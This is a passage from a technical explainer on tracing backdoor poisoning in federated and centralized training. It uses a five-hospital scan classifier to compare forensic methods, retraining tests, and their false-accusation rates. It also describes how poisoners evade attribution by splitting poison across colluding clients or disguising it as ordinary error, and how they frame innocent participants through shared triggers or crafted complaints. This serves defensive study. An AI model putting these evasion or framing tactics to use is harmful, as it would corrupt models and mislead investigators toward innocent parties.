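Commitments ease the conflict a little. A hospital can delete its scans and the secret random number and leave the commitment in place, since the commitment reveals nothing about any patient. However, the commitment can no longer prove anything once the data it would be checked against is gone. The consortium could keep commitments and signatures for the life of the model, and the scans or encrypted updates for a shorter, fixed period. A backdoor discovered after that period would be much harder to trace.

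Even within the period, erasing a single patient's scan is a problem if hospital 3 made one commitment to all 4,000 scans, because the remaining 3,999 no longer match it. Separate commitments for each scan, as in ZkAudit, solve this, but they also let hospital 3 delete exactly the 400 poisoned scans and say that the patients asked for it. The hospitals would therefore also have to log deletions, with a date and a reason that someone outside the hospital can check.

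## How far an accusation can be trusted

Signed updates and commitments can prove what hospital 3 contributed, and an influence score can link that contribution to the radiologist's scan. To support an accusation, investigators also have to establish that poisoning caused the error, how often their method flags innocent contributors, whether the error would disappear without hospital 3's contribution, and who was to blame for what the hospital sent.

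### Was it poisoning?

FLForensics will label someone malicious even when the error was an ordinary mistake, so investigators should rule that out first. Jia and colleagues do this by dividing the second score by the first, both of which the method already computes for each suspect cluster. If every ratio lies between 0.2 and 5, the suspects affected the misclassified input and the comparison input to a similar degree, and the researchers treat the error as ordinary.

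In the earlier example, hospital 1's ratio was 0.72 and hospital 3's was 0. Zero is outside the range, so the check indicates poisoning. If hospital 3 had been honest, hospital 1 would have been the only suspect, and its ratio of 0.72 would have prevented a false accusation.

Jia and colleagues tested the check on 50 errors caused by poisoning and 50 ordinary ones. It correctly identified 96% of the poisoning errors and 98% of the ordinary ones, which means one false alarm. With only 50 ordinary errors tested, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 11%. The rate matters because ordinary errors are much more common than poisoning. Suppose the hospitals check 1,000 reported errors, five of which come from poisoning. At the published rates, they would catch about five poisoning errors and raise about 20 false alarms, so four out of five alarms would be wrong.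 Pasting the white square onto other scans would quickly rule out most of these false alarms.

For centralized training, the corresponding check is the first round of Poison Forensics, which rules out poisoning if it can clear neither cluster of the data. Shan and colleagues note that an attacker might hide poison among clean clusters to make the attack look like an ordinary mistake. An attack could also look like a mistake without any effort from the attacker, because Clarke and colleagues found that some backdoors need clean examples as well as poisoned ones. If each cluster contains something the backdoor needs, unlearning either one will affect the error, and the investigator will wrongly conclude that nobody poisoned the model.

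### How many of the accused are innocent?

Suppose 100 of a million phones are malicious, and a method catches 95% of malicious phones and wrongly accuses 0.1% of innocent ones. It makes 95 correct accusations and about 1,000 false ones. Now apply the same method to five hospitals, exactly one of which is malicious:

| | A million phones | Five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct accusations | 95 | 0.95 |
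| Expected false accusations | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Chance that an accused participant is malicious | 9% | 99.6% |

Whether 9% is good enough depends on how the accusation is used. The operator loses almost nothing by blocking 1,095 phones, even if most of them had no part in the poisoning, but nobody could justify taking their owners to court.

A second test with the same error rates would narrow the list to about 90 malicious phones and one innocent one if its errors were independent of the first test's, but often they won't be. An innocent phone that scored high because its owner's data is unusual will probably score high again when the investigator repeats the calculation with a different input carrying the same trigger.

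The 99.6% figure for hospitals assumes a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, researchers would need to test about 3,000 innocent participants without any false accusations. FLForensics accused six of 1,056 honest clients in its main tests, or about 0.6%.

A threshold can also produce more false accusations than planned. Rose and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. UTrace's rate was zero in many tests but reached 0.4% in one with 20 owners, and unlearning's reached 2.5%. At 2.5%, the chance that an accused hospital is guilty falls from 99.6% to about 90%. If there is only an even chance that any of the hospitals poisoned the model, the chance of guilt falls to about 81%.

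#### A small group can still go wrong

The arithmetic is better for small groups only if the method works on them. *FedAttr* (2026) deals with a related problem, finding which of ten clients fine-tuned a language model on watermarked text, which carries a hidden mark that a statistical test can detect. Directly scoring each client's update led to accusations against 57% of the innocent clients. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in FLForensics, failed with only ten clients, and the researchers had to replace it for their comparison.

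The direct scores were wrong because the global model biased them. Once that model has picked up the watermark, every client starts the next round from it, including clients that never saw watermarked text. *FedAttr* corrects for this by isolating each client's own effect. In four settings, with three runs of each, it flagged every client that had used watermarked text and no others.

In one setting, direct scoring produced a p-value below $10^{-15}$ while accusing most of the innocent clients. The p-value presumably measures how surprising the result would be if there were no watermark. A low value is therefore evidence that a watermark exists, but it doesn't establish who introduced it. Hospital investigators could likewise accuse innocent hospitals late in training, when all five hospitals' local models would respond to the white square.

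### Does the error disappear without the suspect?

Retraining tests a hospital's contribution to the error more directly than an influence score does, by producing a model without that hospital.

In centralized training, the operator has the data and can retrain the classifier the same way without hospital 3's 4,000 scans. Removing the 3,600 honest scans among them may also change the classifier. If investigators already suspect 400 particular scans, the operator can run a more precise test by restoring those scans' original labels, removing the squares, and retraining with everything else the same. As a control, the operator can make similar changes to another hospital's scans.

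Comparing models trained with and without the suspicious scans takes several runs of each kind, because training involves randomness. Suppose all three models trained with the scans make the error and none of the three trained without them does. If the scans made no difference, chance would produce this split once in 20 times. With five models of each kind, it would do so once in 252 times.

#### Retraining with the clients

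In federated training, the server can't repeat the training without the clients, but Jia and colleagues could in their simulation. For an edge attack on CIFAR-10, in which FLForensics had caught 18 of the 20 malicious clients, they retrained without those 18. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%.

The two missed clients may account for the remaining 5.6%. But the attack uses unusual images without a trigger, and a model trained only by honest clients might also get some of them wrong. The paper gives no figure for such a model. The drop is good evidence against the 18 clients as a group, but it would probably have been about the same if the group had included an innocent client.

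Real clients may refuse to train again or may no longer exist. A guilty client may also behave differently the second time. Suppose the hospitals train five new models, each leaving out one hospital, and hospital 3, which planted the backdoor, now uses clean scans. The backdoor will be missing from all five models, so anyone who looked only at the one trained without hospital 1 would wrongly blame hospital 1.

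The hospitals can detect this problem by also training a model with all five. If the backdoor doesn't return, someone has probably changed their data or behaviour. If the hospitals had committed to their scans before the original training, they could check whether each is using the same ones again. With these precautions, retraining can provide evidence even under secure aggregation, because it doesn't require anyone to see an individual update.

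#### Estimating the missing updates

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces the work for clients by estimating most of their new updates from old ones. The server removes the accused clients, starts again from a new model and goes through the rounds in order. In each round, it must work out what update an honest client would have sent given the new model instead of the old one.

FedRecover treats an update as a gradient and estimates the new one as follows:

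$$\hat g_t^{(i)}=\bar g_t^{(i)}+\tilde H_t^{(i)}\,(\hat w_t-\bar w_t)$$

Here $\bar w_t$ and $\bar g_t^{(i)}$ are the model and client $i$'s update stored during the original training, $\hat w_t$ is the new model, and $\tilde H_t^{(i)}$ is an approximate Hessian, which describes how the client's gradient changes with the model.

With a single parameter, the Hessian is one number. Suppose a client's stored gradient was −4 when the parameter was 1.0. In an earlier round, the client computed gradients for both the old and the new model. The models differed by 0.2 and the gradients by 0.4, so the Hessian is about 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If the new model's parameter is 1.5, the client's estimated gradient is −4 + 2 × 0.5 = −3.

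These estimates gradually become less accurate, so the server still needs exact updates from the clients in some rounds. By default, the clients compute them in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. The server also requests one from a client whenever the estimate for that client contains an unusually large number.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. Both FedRecover and full retraining cut its success rate to 1%, and FedRecover saved the remaining clients 88% of the work on average. Each of them still had to take part in more than 220 of the 2,000 training rounds. The saving would be smaller for the hospitals, because the same settings would require exact updates in about 27 of their 50 rounds.

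A server that has lost contact with all the clients can't use FedRecover. When Cao and colleagues reused the honest clients' stored updates unchanged, the resulting models did little better than random guessing, because the updates were computed for the old models and the new model soon diverges from those. FedRecover also needs the updates from every round, whereas FLForensics can work with those from every tenth round.

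The paper includes a proof that FedRecover's model stays close to a fully retrained one. If both start from the same parameters, the distance between them is at most

$$\frac{\eta M}{1-\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the largest error in an estimated update and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. With $\eta=0.1$, $\mu=1$ and $M=0.01$, the limit is about 0.02. However, the proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, and assumes that the server has removed every malicious client. For a neural network, the investigator therefore has only the experiments to rely on.

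#### A repaired model does not confirm the accusations

Cao and colleagues also found that, under an untargeted attack, FedRecover remained about as accurate as full retraining even when the server had wrongly excluded half of the honest clients. A successful repair is therefore little evidence that each excluded client was guilty.

A repair can also succeed when the server has missed some of the malicious clients. In another test, the missed clients scaled up their updates to make up for the clients the server had removed. The server used an aggregation rule that discards the most extreme values, and the backdoor's success rate stayed low.

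The server can repair a model without accusing anyone. Training the poisoned model further on 1,000 clean examples removed the backdoor about as well as FedRecover did, as long as those examples had the same mix of classes as the original data.

### When two hospitals planted enough poison

Removing one suspect at a time can clear everyone if several of them planted the same backdoor. Suppose that the classifier learns the white-square backdoor from 300 or more poisoned scans but not from fewer. The result of retraining then depends on how hospitals 2 and 3 divided the poison:

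| Poisoned scans at hospital 2 | Poisoned scans at hospital 3 | Without hospital 2 | Without hospital 3 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone | Backdoor gone |
| 200 | 200 | Backdoor gone | Backdoor gone | Backdoor gone |
| 400 | 400 | Backdoor remains | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone |
| 100 | 400 | Backdoor remains | Backdoor gone | Backdoor gone |

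If two hospitals each have 400 poisoned scans, removing either hospital's data leaves enough poisoned scans to recreate the backdoor. An investigator who tested only one hospital at a time would clear both.

Rose and colleagues prove an idealised version of this result. Let $L_c$ be the loss on clean data, $L_p$ the loss on poisoned data and $\alpha$ the share of clean data. Training minimises

$$L(w)=\alpha L_c(w)+(1-\alpha)L_p(w).$$

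If some parameters minimise both losses, they also minimise the total for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and parameters that miss either minimum do worse. The mixture therefore doesn't affect which models are best, as long as it includes some of each kind of data.

A backdoor can satisfy this condition, because a flexible model can learn one rule for scans with a white square and another for scans without it. In the idealised setting, every hospital has either the same clean dataset or the same poisoned one. With three clean hospitals and two poisoned ones, removing one poisoned hospital raises $\alpha$ from 3/5 to 3/4 and leaves the best models unchanged. The poison loses its effect only when both poisoned hospitals are removed and $\alpha$ reaches 1.

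More accurate unlearning would make the problem worse. Approximate unlearning trains the model to favor no class on hospital 3's poisoned scans, which also weakens its response to the same square on hospital 2's scans. Under the formula by Rose and colleagues, with two classes and equal amounts of poison at each hospital, unlearning hospital 3 would lower the probability of the wrong answer from 99% to about 75%. Exact retraining without hospital 3 would leave it at 99%.

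Investigators can also run the test in reverse by adding one suspect's data to data they trust. If two suspect hospitals have 400 poisoned scans each, either set will recreate the backdoor when combined with the trusted scans from hospitals 1, 4 and 5. If they have 200 each, this test misses both because neither set is enough alone, but removing one hospital at a time reveals them.

With five hospitals, the operator can train a model on each of the 31 possible combinations. With 100 clients, there are more than $10^{30}$ combinations, so investigators would have to use influence scores to decide which groups to test.

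### Who is responsible?

In the last row of the table, the backdoor works in every combination that includes hospital 3 and in no others. Hospital 2's 100 poisoned scans make no difference, so retraining will never implicate hospital 2, even though someone there tried to poison the model. Conversely, a hospital can cause an error without anyone there having done anything wrong.

Suppose a scanner at hospital 3's screening clinic stamps a white square on every image. Nearly all the clinic's patients are healthy, and all the labels are correct. The classifier may still learn to treat a white square as a sign of health and then miss a tumour in a scan that has one. Hospital 3 would get a high influence score, and the error would disappear if the operator retrained without the clinic's scans. A clean-label attacker could have produced the same training data on purpose.

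Several explanations are also possible when the labels are false. A member of staff may have altered the 400 scans, an intruder may have done so, or an outside company may have supplied them in that state. If the hospital trains on identical scans in the same way, its updates will be the same in every case. No calculation on those updates can distinguish between the explanations, so investigators need other evidence:

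| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Malicious member of staff | Edits from that person's account, and original scans without squares in the archive |
| Intruder | Unfamiliar logins, malware, or edits at times when the account's owner was absent |
| Bad data supplier | Squares and false labels in the files as delivered, and similar files at other customers |
| Honest mistake | Squares in the scanner's original output, or a software fault that explains the labels |

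The appropriate response also differs. Shan and colleagues mention dropping an unreliable data vendor and securing a breached server. If an intruder had used hospital 3's computer, permanently excluding the hospital would make little sense, and the intruder might move on to hospital 4.

In federated training on phones, the accused accounts may be fakes, and the attacker loses little if they are blocked. Cao and colleagues point to existing methods that detect fake accounts from IP addresses, network behaviour and social connections. Such evidence could link many of the accounts to one operator, which influence scores alone can't do. IP addresses need careful interpretation, though, because innocent phones on the same network can share one.

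#### Complaints designed to incriminate someone

The person who reports an error may also be dishonest. Rose and colleagues assume that people report errors in good faith, but acknowledge that someone could submit a misleading case to incriminate a data owner. Shan and colleagues call this a "false flag" attack. They expect it to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data and have to solve a harder optimisation problem than in an ordinary evasion attack.

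A rough version might take less effort. In the UTrace example, hospital 4's clean scan of a healthy patient with a scar and a white name tag got the highest possible influence score. Suppose hospital 4 had 40 such scans and an outsider knew about them. The outsider could look for a diseased patient's scan with similar features, add a name tag and submit it to the classifier. If the classifier got it wrong, the complaint would describe a real error and point to hospital 4. Averaging the top 32 scores wouldn't help, because all 32 could come from these scans.

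A signed receipt would prove that the classifier gave a particular answer to a particular scan, but not that the scan was a fair example. A better safeguard is to test the suspected trigger on scans the complainant never touched. An attack on one specific input has no trigger to test, so it is harder to distinguish from a crafted complaint. Jia and colleagues leave the security of FLForensics against crafted inputs to future work.

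#### Framing someone during training

A poisoner can also try to cast suspicion on someone else during training. Suppose hospital 3 uses hospital 4's white name tag as its trigger instead of a plain square. Most of hospital 4's tagged patients are healthy, so its honest updates also teach the model to associate the tag with health.

In the three-parameter example used for FLForensics, hospital 3's update was (0, −0.02, 0.10), where the last number now refers to the tag. If hospital 4's honest update is (0, −0.02, 0.05), its first score is 0.015 and its second is 0. The ratio of the second score to the first is then 0, the same as hospital 3's, so comparing ratios would implicate both hospitals.

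In a related attack on contribution scores by Gao and colleagues, one client adds a small batch of synthetic examples each round from classes that are rare or missing in its own data. The client adjusts these examples until their gradient resembles the global model's latest change in direction and length.

The goal there is to gain credit, but Gao and colleagues warn that manipulated scores could also lead a system to misidentify harmful participants. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which an attacker makes a traceback method blame a chosen innocent client for poisoning, so it is unclear how difficult this would be.

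Cryptography can rule out some forms of framing. Mishra and colleagues prove that nobody can pin a protocol fault on an honest client in VeilFL. Their proof starts from a secret number $u$ that each client holds, with a matching value $U=g^u$ that can later link a fault to that client. To submit something in the client's name, an attacker would have to find $u$ from $U$. This is easy with small numbers. If $5^u$ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, a few attempts give $u=6$. With the very large numbers used in practice, no known method is fast enough on today's computers.

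An honest client submits only once per round, so if two submissions appear in its name, at least one is forged. A genuine submission passes the length check as long as both servers follow the protocol, and nobody can alter it afterwards without finding two messages with the same hash.

But these guarantees cover only duplicate submissions and failed length checks. A thief with hospital 3's secret number can still act in its name, and hospital 4's honest updates can still get an incriminating influence score. Shan and colleagues therefore want a person to confirm the result of a traceback before anyone makes a lasting decision, and they think blame can be assigned only with reliable records of where the data came from.
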